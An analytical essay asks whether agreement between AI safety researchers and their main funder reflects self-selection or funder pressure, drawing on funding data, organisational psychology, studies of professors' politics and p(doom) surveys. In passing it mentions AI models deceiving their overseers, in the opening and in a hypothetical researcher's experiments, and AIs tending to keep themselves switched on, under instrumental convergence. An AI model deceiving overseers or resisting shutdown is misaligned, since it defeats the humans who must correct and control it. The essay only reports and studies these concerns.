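# Self-selection of like-minded researchers as an explanation for agreement in AI safety

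## The field, its main funder and two explanations of agreement

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the field focuses on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its researchers test whether AI models deceive the people who train them, look for ways to keep control of a system whose goals have gone wrong, and draft rules for the companies that build the largest models. Many of them agree with the philanthropists who fund this work that AI could be disastrous for everyone, perhaps soon, and that the danger deserves far more money and talent than it gets. One explanation for the agreement is that researchers fear losing their grants. Another is that the field attracts people who already think this way and loses those who stop.

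The field grew up largely outside universities. Transformer's late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years earlier. A few academics joined later, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Most of their colleagues dismissed the subject until recently; David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that they had thought it "very fringe". Today AI companies and non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research do much of the work, alongside universities and government institutes. But for most of the field's history, newcomers had to seek it out, usually through one of two communities.

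Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It began with malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and now ranks AI among its top causes. Its members came to AI by asking of each cause how much is at stake, how few others are working on it and how much extra money would help. A small chance of an enormous loss can rank very high by these criteria, particularly if hardly anyone else is working to prevent it. EA accounts for only a small part of the world's work on global health or animal welfare, but Transformer describes it as dominant in AI safety, partly because it arrived early.

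The rationalist community grew around the online forum LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writings, especially the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking. Brennan gives an insider's account of the community in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Members prize "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing what follows from their beliefs and acting on it. Many of them expect AI with general, human-level abilities very soon, and many of those expect it to cause human extinction without a heroic effort to prevent it. Anyone who holds both beliefs and takes them seriously has an obvious reason to change careers. The community has close links with EA, and safety researchers also publish and argue on LessWrong.

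### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it wanted to serve many donors, and it turned its programmes into funds that others can pay into. Most of the money still comes from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving for 2025, across all causes, at over $1 billion, with a little over $200 million of that from other donors.

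The donors and the field both have roots in effective altruism (EA). Forbes India's *Change agents* attributes the couple's early interest in AI to their embrace of EA, although Tuna prefers to emphasise the ideas rather than the label. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that EA's aim of using evidence to help others as much as possible is "pretty core" to the organisation, but that many of its staff come from outside EA.

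Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has risen steeply. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, counted more than $205 million for this area since January 2024. That figure is now far too low. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 across technical safety, security and field-building, and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its public grants database lags behind its commitments and omits some of the biggest, which may be why outside counts are low.

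Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best source for a comparison with other philanthropists. Manifund is a small grant-making platform and includes itself in the list. The figures are rough, and those for 2026 are partly targets.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
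| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32m | $138m |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. The 2025 share is slightly too high because the $409 million includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. With Coefficient's own narrower figure of $351 million, the share is 69%. The totals also count some money twice because funders on the list give to one another.

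The fall to 54% overstates how much funding has diversified for ordinary applicants, because the newer money is hard for them to reach. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, has no application route for safety work. Longview had no open call for proposals in November 2026, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not answer most proposals. Of the six largest funders, that leaves Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both distribute Moskovitz's money. In 2026 he became the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second donor, alongside the investor Jaan Tallinn, and covered $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on the AI boom. If so, a crash would shrink the main source of funding and its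 chief alternative together.

AI companies and governments also pay for safety work, and philanthropy's share of the total is uncertain. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, when national institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere turned "a one-donor field" into an international one. It also reports that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Its data probably miss much philanthropy. It finds roughly $1 million of grants for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, while Coefficient Giving reports $157 million for technical safety in 2025 alone. Coefficient's yearly total has also grown about sixfold since 2024, so philanthropy may again exceed government funding.

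Individual public programmes are small by comparison. The UK's Alignment Project has over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026, and not all of it is public money, since OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing time, which it values at $250 million over five years, to outside safety and security researchers in the UK.

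The largest gap is the companies' spending on their own safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of staffing to conclude that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That would still be a sizeable group in a field this small, and expensive to employ. So although Coefficient provides more than half of the philanthropic funding, its share of all funding is smaller and unknown. Its influence is strongest over independent non-profits. Berger told Smith that infrastructure such as Redwood Research clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

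### The case for funder pressure

Funder pressure means that researchers hide or change their views for fear of losing grants. This can happen even when a funder sincerely welcomes criticism, if its grantees are unsure that it does and have a lot to lose.

Researchers who fall out with Coefficient have a lot to lose, because they have few other places to apply and some of those draw on the same fortune. In Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), funding for a single project typically lasts between six months and two years, so people who live on such grants soon have to apply again. The call lists some topics as favourites and sets a high bar for others, including conceptual work on how dangerous powerful AI is. It warns that the funder may ask applicants to connect their proposals to its own motivations, chiefly the fear that AI systems will acquire goals nobody gave them.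 Applicants who find that fear far-fetched can make the connection anyway or look for money elsewhere. However, the call also describes this kind of misalignment as speculative and invites applications from people who have barely thought about it. It is evidence that the funder prefers certain research, but much weaker evidence that it penalises dissent.

Researchers and grantmakers in this field share offices, friends and sometimes homes, so news of a dispute spreads quickly. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found "contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received one payment, but the fund's donors refused to pay the rest. Manifund, which reports the episode, does not connect it with doubts about AI risk. Other grantees could now see, however, that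 a funder may withhold recommended money because of something a person has said.

The explanation is hard to dismiss because the silence it predicts, called a chilling effect, leaves no trace. Nobody sends a threat, and there is no record of the blog post that a researcher decided not to write. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's staff vetted papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers who expected trouble avoided those projects. That pressure came from an employer, but a grantee can make the same calculation about a funder.

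This strength is also a weakness, because if silence leaves no trace, frightened sceptics and sincere believers look the same from outside, and the absence of open dissent supports neither reading. Some open dissent does exist. Transformer's article accuses the field of groupthink and names its own main funder among the "tight circle" of donors behind it. One such article doesn't show that a junior researcher would feel equally free to criticise, but it is some evidence against the idea that Coefficient's money silences everyone who receives it.

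### The same opinion by six routes

The self-selection explanation holds that agreement begins before researchers receive any grants. People who find the case for AI risk convincing look for work on it, while people who find it silly choose other careers. A few researchers later change their minds, and they tend to leave the field. The funder's founders took their ideas from effective altruism, which also influenced many of the researchers, so the two sides agree for much the same reason that members of a political party do. On this account, the researchers are sincere and would say the same if the money came from somewhere else, and Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before Open Philanthropy began to fund the subject in 2015.

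Agreement could have explanations other than self-selection and funder pressure. In an invented example, Ines studies deception in AI models at a small non-profit and lives on a two-year grant from a large foundation. A colleague asks for her p(doom), the probability she puts on AI causing an existential catastrophe. (Surveys differ in how they define the catastrophe and in the time limit they set.) Ines answers 20%, and the official who handles her grant would answer the same. Any of the following could have produced the match.

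- Self-selection is people's own choice to enter or avoid a field because of what they already believe. Ines was at 20% as a student and turned down a job in finance for that reason. Her flatmate, at 1%, took the job.
- Gatekeeper selection is the choice by programmes and employers of whom to admit, where shared beliefs count in the applicant's favour. Ines and an equally able sceptic applied for the same post, and the interviewers thought that she had the better grasp of the problem.
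- Funder selection is a funder's choice of which people and programmes to pay for. It changes the make-up of a field without changing anyone's mind. The foundation backed Ines's employer and turned down a group that thinks the danger is overblown.
- Attrition is departure from the field. It shifts the average view when dissenters leave at a higher rate. Ines once had nine colleagues, six at 20% like her and three at 2%, and the average in the office was 14.6%. The three sceptics left, and the average is now 20%, although Ines has not moved at all.
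- Persuasion is a change of belief caused by arguments or evidence. Ines arrived at 2%, then watched a model deceive its overseers in her own experiments, and revised her estimate.
- Funder pressure, in its plainest form, leaves Ines at 2% in private. She says 20% because her renewal is due in the spring. In a subtler form she repeats the number until she believes it.

Several of these explanations can be true of her at once. She might have chosen the field with an estimate of 10% already in mind, been selected over a sceptic, and then read something that raised her estimate to 20%. The explanations can also be hard to tell apart, for instance when a funder pays for the programme that decides whom to admit. Self-selection and gatekeeper selection both happen along the recruitment route, the sequence of groups, courses, fellowships and advice by which a newcomer reaches a job in AI safety.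 Persuasion can happen there too, and it is hard to separate from selection. A student who finishes an introductory course worried about AI, for example, may have been worried before it began.

Her answer of 20% doesn't show how she came to give it. Knowing her estimate from before she joined the field would help distinguish self-selection, which requires that it was already close to 20%, from persuasion, which requires that it wasn't. Asking her confidentially would help detect funder pressure, but only if she has been giving an answer she doesn't believe. If she has talked herself into the belief, she will give the same answer in private.

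## The argument that self-selection explains the agreement

One researcher's history cannot settle the question, because self-selection is a claim about the make-up of a whole field. As a numbered argument it looks like this:

1. AI safety researchers and their funders agree on certain claims, chiefly that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe and that preventing one deserves far more money and talent than it gets.
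2. Most people enter the field only if they already accept those claims.
3. Those who cease to accept them tend to leave.
4. Neither entry nor exit depends on fear of the funder.

It follows that the agreement would exist even if nobody feared the funder.

### How each premise could fail

The premise that researchers and funders agree would fail if confidential surveys found researchers' p(doom) estimates scattered across the whole range, or clustered well below their funders' estimates. The premise could also be true but too vague to support the argument. Nearly everyone accepts that AI carries some risk, so agreement on that needs no special explanation. The argument requires researchers and funders to agree on claims that many informed outsiders reject.

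The premise about entry is false if newcomers arrive with ordinary views and change them later. Suppose a hundred machine-learning graduates join safety organisations with an average p(doom) of 3%, much like their classmates, and two years later their average is 20%. Something inside the field has changed their minds, or at least their answers, and entry explains little of the agreement. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals invited people who had barely thought about misalignment, so there are probably some newcomers of this kind. The premise doesn't specify why people accepted the claims before they entered. It covers both a student who read a good argument at nineteen and applied for a fellowship at twenty-two, and one who has always distrusted machines.

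The premise about exit would fail if the people who leave held the same views as those who stay, as they might if most departures were about pay, exhaustion or the end of a grant. If the most alarmed researchers were the most likely to leave, departures would lower the field's average level of alarm. The premise would also fail if doubters stayed. That would create a further problem for the argument, because doubters who depend on a salary and a grant renewal are the sort of people on whom funder pressure would work.

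The hardest thing to check is whether fear affects who enters and leaves the field, because it can influence people before they take a job. A doctoral student who thinks the danger is overblown may not apply for a safety fellowship because she expects the funder's friends to rate her lower for it. A researcher with new doubts may leave to avoid having to defend them. Both would look like ordinary self-selection and attrition in any statistics on the field. Interviews with people who left, or who considered applying and didn't, would be better evidence. If many of them named the funder's likely reaction as a reason, the premise would be false. A funder that pays for courses and fellowships can also shape who enters without frightening anyone, in which case the premise would be true but much less reassuring.

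The argument also works only if its filters are strong. If only a few doubters are kept out of the field, and most researchers stay in it regardless of what they come to think, the field will contain plenty of open disagreement. The words "most" and "tend" in the argument must therefore describe effects large enough to produce the existing level of agreement.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

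The premises support the conclusion that the agreement is no evidence of funder pressure, since it would exist without such pressure. A defender of the field might also conclude that there is little funder pressure, but the premises don't support this stronger claim.

Imagine a non-profit with ten researchers who all joined because they feared AI and still do. Two former colleagues stopped believing in the danger and left for finance. When joining or leaving, nobody thought about the foundation that pays for the office, so all four premises hold. Eight of the ten are nevertheless afraid of the foundation. They think it backs the wrong projects, but they keep quiet because the office would close without its grant. Their fear doesn't affect what they say about p(doom), because they sincerely agree with the foundation about that, but it could if new evidence gave them doubts and they couldn't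 afford to leave.

How much suspicion the agreement should arouse depends on how likely it would be without pressure. Take 1,000 imaginary fields and suppose that serious funder pressure exists in 300 of them, which makes the prior probability 30%. Where there is serious pressure, researchers and funders agree 95% of the time, so 285 of the 300 fields show agreement. If self-selection makes agreement 90% likely even without pressure, 630 of the other 700 fields show it too. That makes 915 fields with agreement, of which 285, or 31%, have serious pressure. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in one line:

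P(pressure | agreement) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

Learning that everyone agrees therefore changes the estimate by about one percentage point. Now suppose people's beliefs have little effect on whether they enter the field, so agreement is only 30% likely without pressure. Then 210 of the 700 fields without pressure show agreement, and the estimate rises to 58%.

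| Chance of agreement without pressure | Agreeing fields with pressure | Agreeing fields without pressure | Probability of pressure, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 210 | 58% |
| 60% | 285 | 420 | 40% |
| 90% | 285 | 630 | 31% |
| 100% | 285 | 700 | 29% |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and the 30% prior is only an illustration, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that prior. With strong self-selection, someone who began at 70% would end at 71%. People who already suspected pressure should therefore suspect it about as much as before, but they should stop citing the agreement as their reason.

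The bottom row of the table shows why the strong conclusion does not follow. Even if selection made agreement certain, the estimate would fall only to 29%. Lowering it from 31% to 5% would require a further observation that is more than eight times as likely in a field without serious pressure as in a field with it. Confidential answers that match public ones might lower it part of the way.

The 90% figure is also plausible only for claims that affect who joins the field. Students don't take up AI safety because they admire Coefficient Giving's choice of grants. If researchers praised those choices as uniformly as they accept the danger of AI, self-selection would not explain the praise well. Unless the choices were plainly excellent, the calculation would be closer to the one that gives 58%.

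### Schneider's model of organisations

Psychologists who study workplaces have long thought that a group can become uniform without anyone enforcing it. The best-known version of this idea is Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, from 1987. Founders set up an organisation around their own aims. People apply if the place seems to suit them (attraction), managers hire the applicants who seem to suit the place (selection), and those who don't fit leave (attrition). The staff become more alike with each round. Founders can influence an organisation long after they have left, because the people they attracted go on attracting others like themselves.

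Schneider uses "attraction" for self-selection and "selection" for selection by gatekeepers. No step in the cycle requires anyone to be afraid. The model also fits the early history of AI safety, when newcomers had to seek out a few founders with strong convictions.

The evidence for the model is weaker than its popularity suggests. Bretz, Ash and Dreher, in *Do People Make the Place?*, tested its starting point, that different organisations attract different sorts of people. Their participants received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, and the researchers concluded that people drawn to different organisations are substantially similar. If attraction is that weak, the similarity within an organisation must come mostly from who is hired and who leaves.

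Schneider's model also doesn't transfer easily to AI safety. It concerns the personalities and goals of people in a single organisation, whereas AI safety is a field of many organisations whose members agree about a matter of fact. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a university research group's guide to the model, extends it to online communities, where people who don't fit stop logging in. This version fits LessWrong better than a model of a company does, but attrition is harder to study in a forum because members can leave without resigning.

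### Why professors lean left

The politics of American professors are a closer parallel, and sociologists have much better data on them. Gross and Fosse report in *Why are professors liberal?* (2012) that in both a 2007 survey and a long-running national one, 43% or 44% of professors called themselves liberal (left of centre, in American usage) and 9% called themselves conservative. Neil Gross, a sociologist then at the University of British Columbia, thinks most of the imbalance comes from self-selection, though some conservatives blame discrimination.

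*Self-selection and "liberal" professions* (2015), an essay on Gross's work, lays out the possibilities with marbles. Red and green marbles rain down in equal numbers on two urns, and the urn on the left ends up 65% green. Perhaps green marbles prefer that urn, or red ones avoid it. Perhaps a filter at its mouth bumps red marbles away. Or perhaps some marbles change colour once they are inside. A count of the marbles in the urn cannot distinguish among these, so researchers have to look at the marbles before they land, at the filter, or at what happens inside. The studies of professors do some of each. (The essay's marbles never leave the urn, so it has no place for attrition.)

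Gross and his colleague Ethan Fosse pooled data from 1974 to 2008 from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about their politics and other subjects. The data included 326 professors. They calculated how much of the political gap between professors and other Americans would be expected from other differences between the two groups. Professors are more likely to have advanced degrees, and their incomes are low for their education. They are also more tolerant of controversial ideas and less likely to belong to theologically conservative Protestant churches. Inside Higher Ed reported that differences like these account for 43% of the gap.

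Gross and Fosse's theory for the remainder is that academic work has acquired a reputation as a liberal occupation, much as nursing has a reputation as a female one, so young liberals consider it and young conservatives mostly don't. They think most committed conservatives never consider becoming professors, just as committed liberals don't consider joining the police. They concede that their data could not test this directly. *Small Fish Big Pond*, a review of Gross's later book for the American Association of University Professors, describes how he thinks the reputation arose. A debate over academic freedom around 1915 drew attention to some professors' risky opinions, public controversies such as the McCarthy-era attacks reinforced the impression, and each generation of students then chose careers accordingly. If he is right, a small initial imbalance can sustain itself for a century.

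Better evidence on entry came from Fosse, Gross and Jeremy Freese, who used a database that had tracked thousands of Americans since adolescence. They compared those who went on to seek doctorates with everyone in the sample who had finished college. *Liberal Academic Self-Selection* (Jaschik, 2011) reports that 35% of all the college graduates were liberal and 23% conservative, compared with 49% and 18% of those seeking doctorates. The study gives little support to the idea that graduate school makes students more liberal. Some doctoral students moved left during their studies, but so did many people of the same age who had stopped at a first degree, and the doctoral students were slightly more likely than those people to become more conservative.

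By these figures, liberals outnumber conservatives by about 1.5 to 1 among college graduates, 2.7 to 1 among those seeking doctorates, and nearly 5 to 1 among professors. The comparison with professors is rough because they are older and answered different surveys, and Jaschik notes that the doctoral figures broadly match those for young professors. Still, something besides self-selection could raise the ratio between enrolling and getting a permanent job. No equivalent study exists of people entering AI safety. One that recorded students' beliefs before their first course would be more useful than further surveys of people already in the field.

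Gross, Fosse and Joseph Ma also tested whether graduate programmes treat prospective applicants differently because of their politics. Posing as students about to apply for doctorates, they e-mailed the directors of graduate programmes in leading departments of sociology, political science, economics, history and English. The e-mails described similar academic records, but some left out politics while others mentioned a few months of work on either Barack Obama's or John McCain's presidential campaign. Raters with a mix of political views scored the replies for speed, information, warmth and enthusiasm, and the researchers found no statistically significant bias. In *The Intersection of Racial and Partisan Discrimination*, Druckman and Shafranek describe a later e-mail experiment on four-year colleges, which also found no direct evidence of political bias.

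Peter Wood, the president of the National Association of Scholars, a group critical of liberal bias in universities, accepted the result but called the experiment worthless. In *A Flawed Experiment*, he argues that most conservatives saw McCain as a moderate, and that a director of graduate studies has no reason to turn away a plausible stranger at first contact. He thinks any bias would appear later, when a committee votes on the applications. A graduate adviser writing for Patheos similarly said from experience that advisers want as many applicants as possible, so they overlook things that other academics would not. Gross and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that prejudice usually shows in quick, unreflective tasks such as answering e-mails, so a strong bias should have been detectable. That is reasonable, but a director answering an e-mail isn't under the same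 pressures as a committee choosing five students from two hundred.

Wood found a deeper problem in one of the study's footnotes, where Gross and his colleagues admit that scholars who reject a discipline's main assumptions get worse reviews, and that it is hard to say whether this is political bias or ordinary academic judgement. AI safety has the same difficulty. When a fellowship turns down an applicant who thinks the standard arguments for AI risk are confused, the selectors may be penalising dissent or may have noticed that she has misunderstood the arguments, and they may not know which themselves.

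The two sides also disagree about what counts as self-selection. Wood told Jaschik that professors may be responsible for some of it, since any bright student can see that joining the profession means spending a lifetime among liberals. Gross agreed that some conservatives may find universities "unwelcoming", but called this self-selection, not exclusion. His definition therefore includes people who stay away because they expect hostility. The argument about AI safety needs a narrower definition, because people who stay away for fear of the funder are counterexamples to its fourth premise. Even if Gross is right about professors, the self-selection his studies establish may be partly due to fear.

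### Selection and concealment together

The best-known evidence of fear comes from two surveys of social psychologists. In 2011 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked the conservatives in an audience of more than 1,000 colleagues to raise their hands, and three did. Several commentators suggested self-selection as the reason. Inbar and Lammers (2012), in *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, agreed that self-selection might contribute but wanted to know whether hostility did too. They invited the 1,939 people on the mailing list of the field's main society to answer two short online surveys. The first received 508 responses and the second, six months later, received 292.

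In private, 6% of respondents to the second survey called themselves conservative overall, about twenty times the share of Haidt's audience who had raised their hands. In the first survey, 18% called themselves conservative on economic issues. Such a large gap between the surveys and the show of hands suggests that some conservatives in Haidt's audience did not raise theirs, although the survey respondents were not the same group and conservatives may have been especially keen to answer.

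The second survey asked respondents how much they would hold a conservative outlook against a colleague or a piece of work, and how much they thought their colleagues would. The table shows the share who chose "somewhat" (the midpoint of a seven-point scale) or higher.

| Decision | Would do so themselves | Think colleagues would |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting someone to a symposium | 14.0% | 29.6% |
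| Reviewing a paper | 18.6% | 34.2% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| Choosing between two equally qualified job candidates | 37.5% | 44.1% |

More liberal respondents were more willing to discriminate, most clearly in hiring. Conservatives also reported a much more hostile climate for their own views than liberals did, averaging 4.7 against 1.9 on the seven-point scale, although fewer than twenty conservatives took part. All these answers concern imagined decisions, and only 15% of the people invited responded. Real discrimination could be rarer than the table suggests, or it could be more common, as Inbar and Lammers believe, because psychologists know they are not supposed to discriminate and may not like to admit it.

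These results are compatible with Gross's. He and his colleagues found no bias in first replies to students, but their e-mail experiment left out psychology. Inbar and Lammers found that some psychologists said they were willing to be biased in hiring, which comes a decade or so later in a career. A field can draw mostly liberal applicants and also frighten the few conservatives who get in. The psychologists feared their colleagues more than any single funder, but colleagues review grant applications, so the two fears are hard to separate. They would be even harder to separate in AI safety, where grantmakers and researchers belong to the same small community.

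### Chomsky's use of the same mechanism

Defenders of AI safety use self-selection to answer an accusation, whereas the linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky used it to make one in February 1996. *Noam Chomsky on Propaganda* (2015) is a transcript of his television interview with the British journalist Andrew Marr about the claim that the Western press works as a propaganda system. Marr asked how it could, since proprietors don't call with instructions, and he took the theory to imply that journalists like himself were censoring themselves. Chomsky said he didn't mean that, and described a "filtering system" that begins in kindergarten and selects for obedience, so that few people who would cause trouble ever reach an important job.

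Marr objected that he knew plenty of difficult, argumentative journalists. Chomsky replied that he knew some too, and that several of the best investigative reporters in America regarded the media as a sham and slipped in what they could when they saw an opening. When Marr asked again how anyone could know that he was censoring himself, Chomsky said he was sure Marr believed everything he said, but "if you believe something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting."

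A defender of AI safety could say the same sentence about a safety researcher instead of a journalist. Chomsky would grant that the researcher is sincere and still object, because his complaint was about the purpose the filter served. In his account, the press sells wealthy audiences to advertisers, and schools and employers promote people whose opinions suit that business. In the self-selection account of AI safety, students choose the field because of their convictions, before any employer has met them. The reply to an objection like Chomsky's therefore depends on who does the filtering and who pays for it, and the researcher's sincerity doesn't show either.

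A researcher's sincerity doesn't show whether she is right. If self-selection makes agreement 90% likely without any pressure to conform, it may make agreement nearly as likely when the shared belief is false. Anyone who accepts the self-selection argument therefore can't treat the field's agreement as a sign of fear or as strong evidence that AI is dangerous. Chomsky advised Marr to set motives aside and check the press coverage case by case, starting with how often it had described the Vietnam War as an American attack on South Vietnam.

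## What AI safety researchers agree on

The self-selection argument assumes that AI safety researchers agree with their funders. They might agree that existential risk from AI deserves serious work, or agree on its size or on which research and policies should come first. These are separate questions. Two researchers can both devote their careers to the risk while one puts it at 5% and the other at 95%, and two who both put it at 20% can disagree about whether to study how models work internally or campaign for a halt to AI development.

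### Whether the danger deserves serious work

Almost all AI safety researchers agree that AI poses an existential risk. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but all 17 accepted at least to some extent that AI is an existential risk. In February 2026, 59 people at a private summit for leaders of the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and all of them put it at 5% or higher.

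Many AI researchers outside the field would accept a weak version of the same claim. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he e-mailed. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both statements.

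Safety researchers differed from everyone else on more specific statements. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
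| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Only seven safety researchers seem to have answered these questions, since every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also paid for the survey. The gaps are large enough to be believable, but the exact figures are unreliable with so few respondents.

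Field also asked how well people knew ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers), and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When he gave respondents a short passage to read, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article on AI, their opinions barely changed.

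### How large the danger is

Estimates of p(doom) are hard to compare because definitions differ and because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, there is no standard method for producing them. Surveys of safety researchers have nevertheless found wide disagreement, whichever definition they used.

In May 2021 a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy or research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. The researcher asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity does too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers from the 44 people who replied were 20% and 30%, and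 answers to the first question ranged from about 2% to 98%.

The researcher had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would give a similar claim more than a 10% chance. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did, so even an insider had overestimated how alarmed the field was. The question was also broader than p(doom), because a pleasant future that fell far short of what was possible could count as "drastically less valuable". One respondent said they would have given a lower number for a future that was actually bad.

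The 2026 summit provides newer figures for a similar group, with a median of 25% and an average of 34% among 59 respondents. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, nine people said 70% or more, and the highest answer was 95%. Some of the spread arose because respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they didn't think was necessarily bad.

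The premise that researchers agree would fail if their confidential estimates of the risk were scattered across the whole range, and they nearly are. Researchers agree only that the risk is at least a few per cent. That is enough to justify working on it, but it leaves major questions open, such as whether to help a careful company build more powerful models. Helping is reasonable for a researcher who puts the risk at 5%, but would be very hard to defend for one who puts it at 95%.

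The spread also counts against the crudest version of funder pressure. If researchers were repeating a number they thought their funder wanted to hear, their answers should bunch together. But these surveys published answers without names, so researchers may be more uniform in public. They may also be hiding alarm rather than doubt. One researcher who discussed the 2021 results admitted to having played down how soon transformative AI might arrive when talking to people who might find their usual estimates off-putting.

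### Other AI researchers and the risk of extinction

Safety researchers still give much higher estimates of the risk from advanced AI than most of their colleagues in machine learning. The best-known comparison comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The figure was also 5% in 2016, although another research team got 2% with a similar question.

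*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the much larger 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts found that between a third and a half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. About 68% thought highly capable AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

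In September 2026 AI Impacts published the results of a further survey round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Researchers gave these answers in 2024, so they are weak evidence of opinion after the advances of the past two years.

| Who answered | Year | Responses | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working on long-term AI risk | 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse than it could have been, from too little safety research | 20% |
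| The same people | 2021 | 44 | The same, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% |
| Machine-learning authors | 2022 | 738 | Extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction | 5% |
| Machine-learning authors | 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or something similar (four wordings) | 5% or 10% |
| Leaders of the safety field | 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

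The leaders' median is up to five times that of the machine-learning authors. Differences in wording, or advances in AI between 2023 and 2026, may explain some of the gap. But the 2021 estimates were already far above 5%, which suggests that most of it reflects a difference in views between the two groups.

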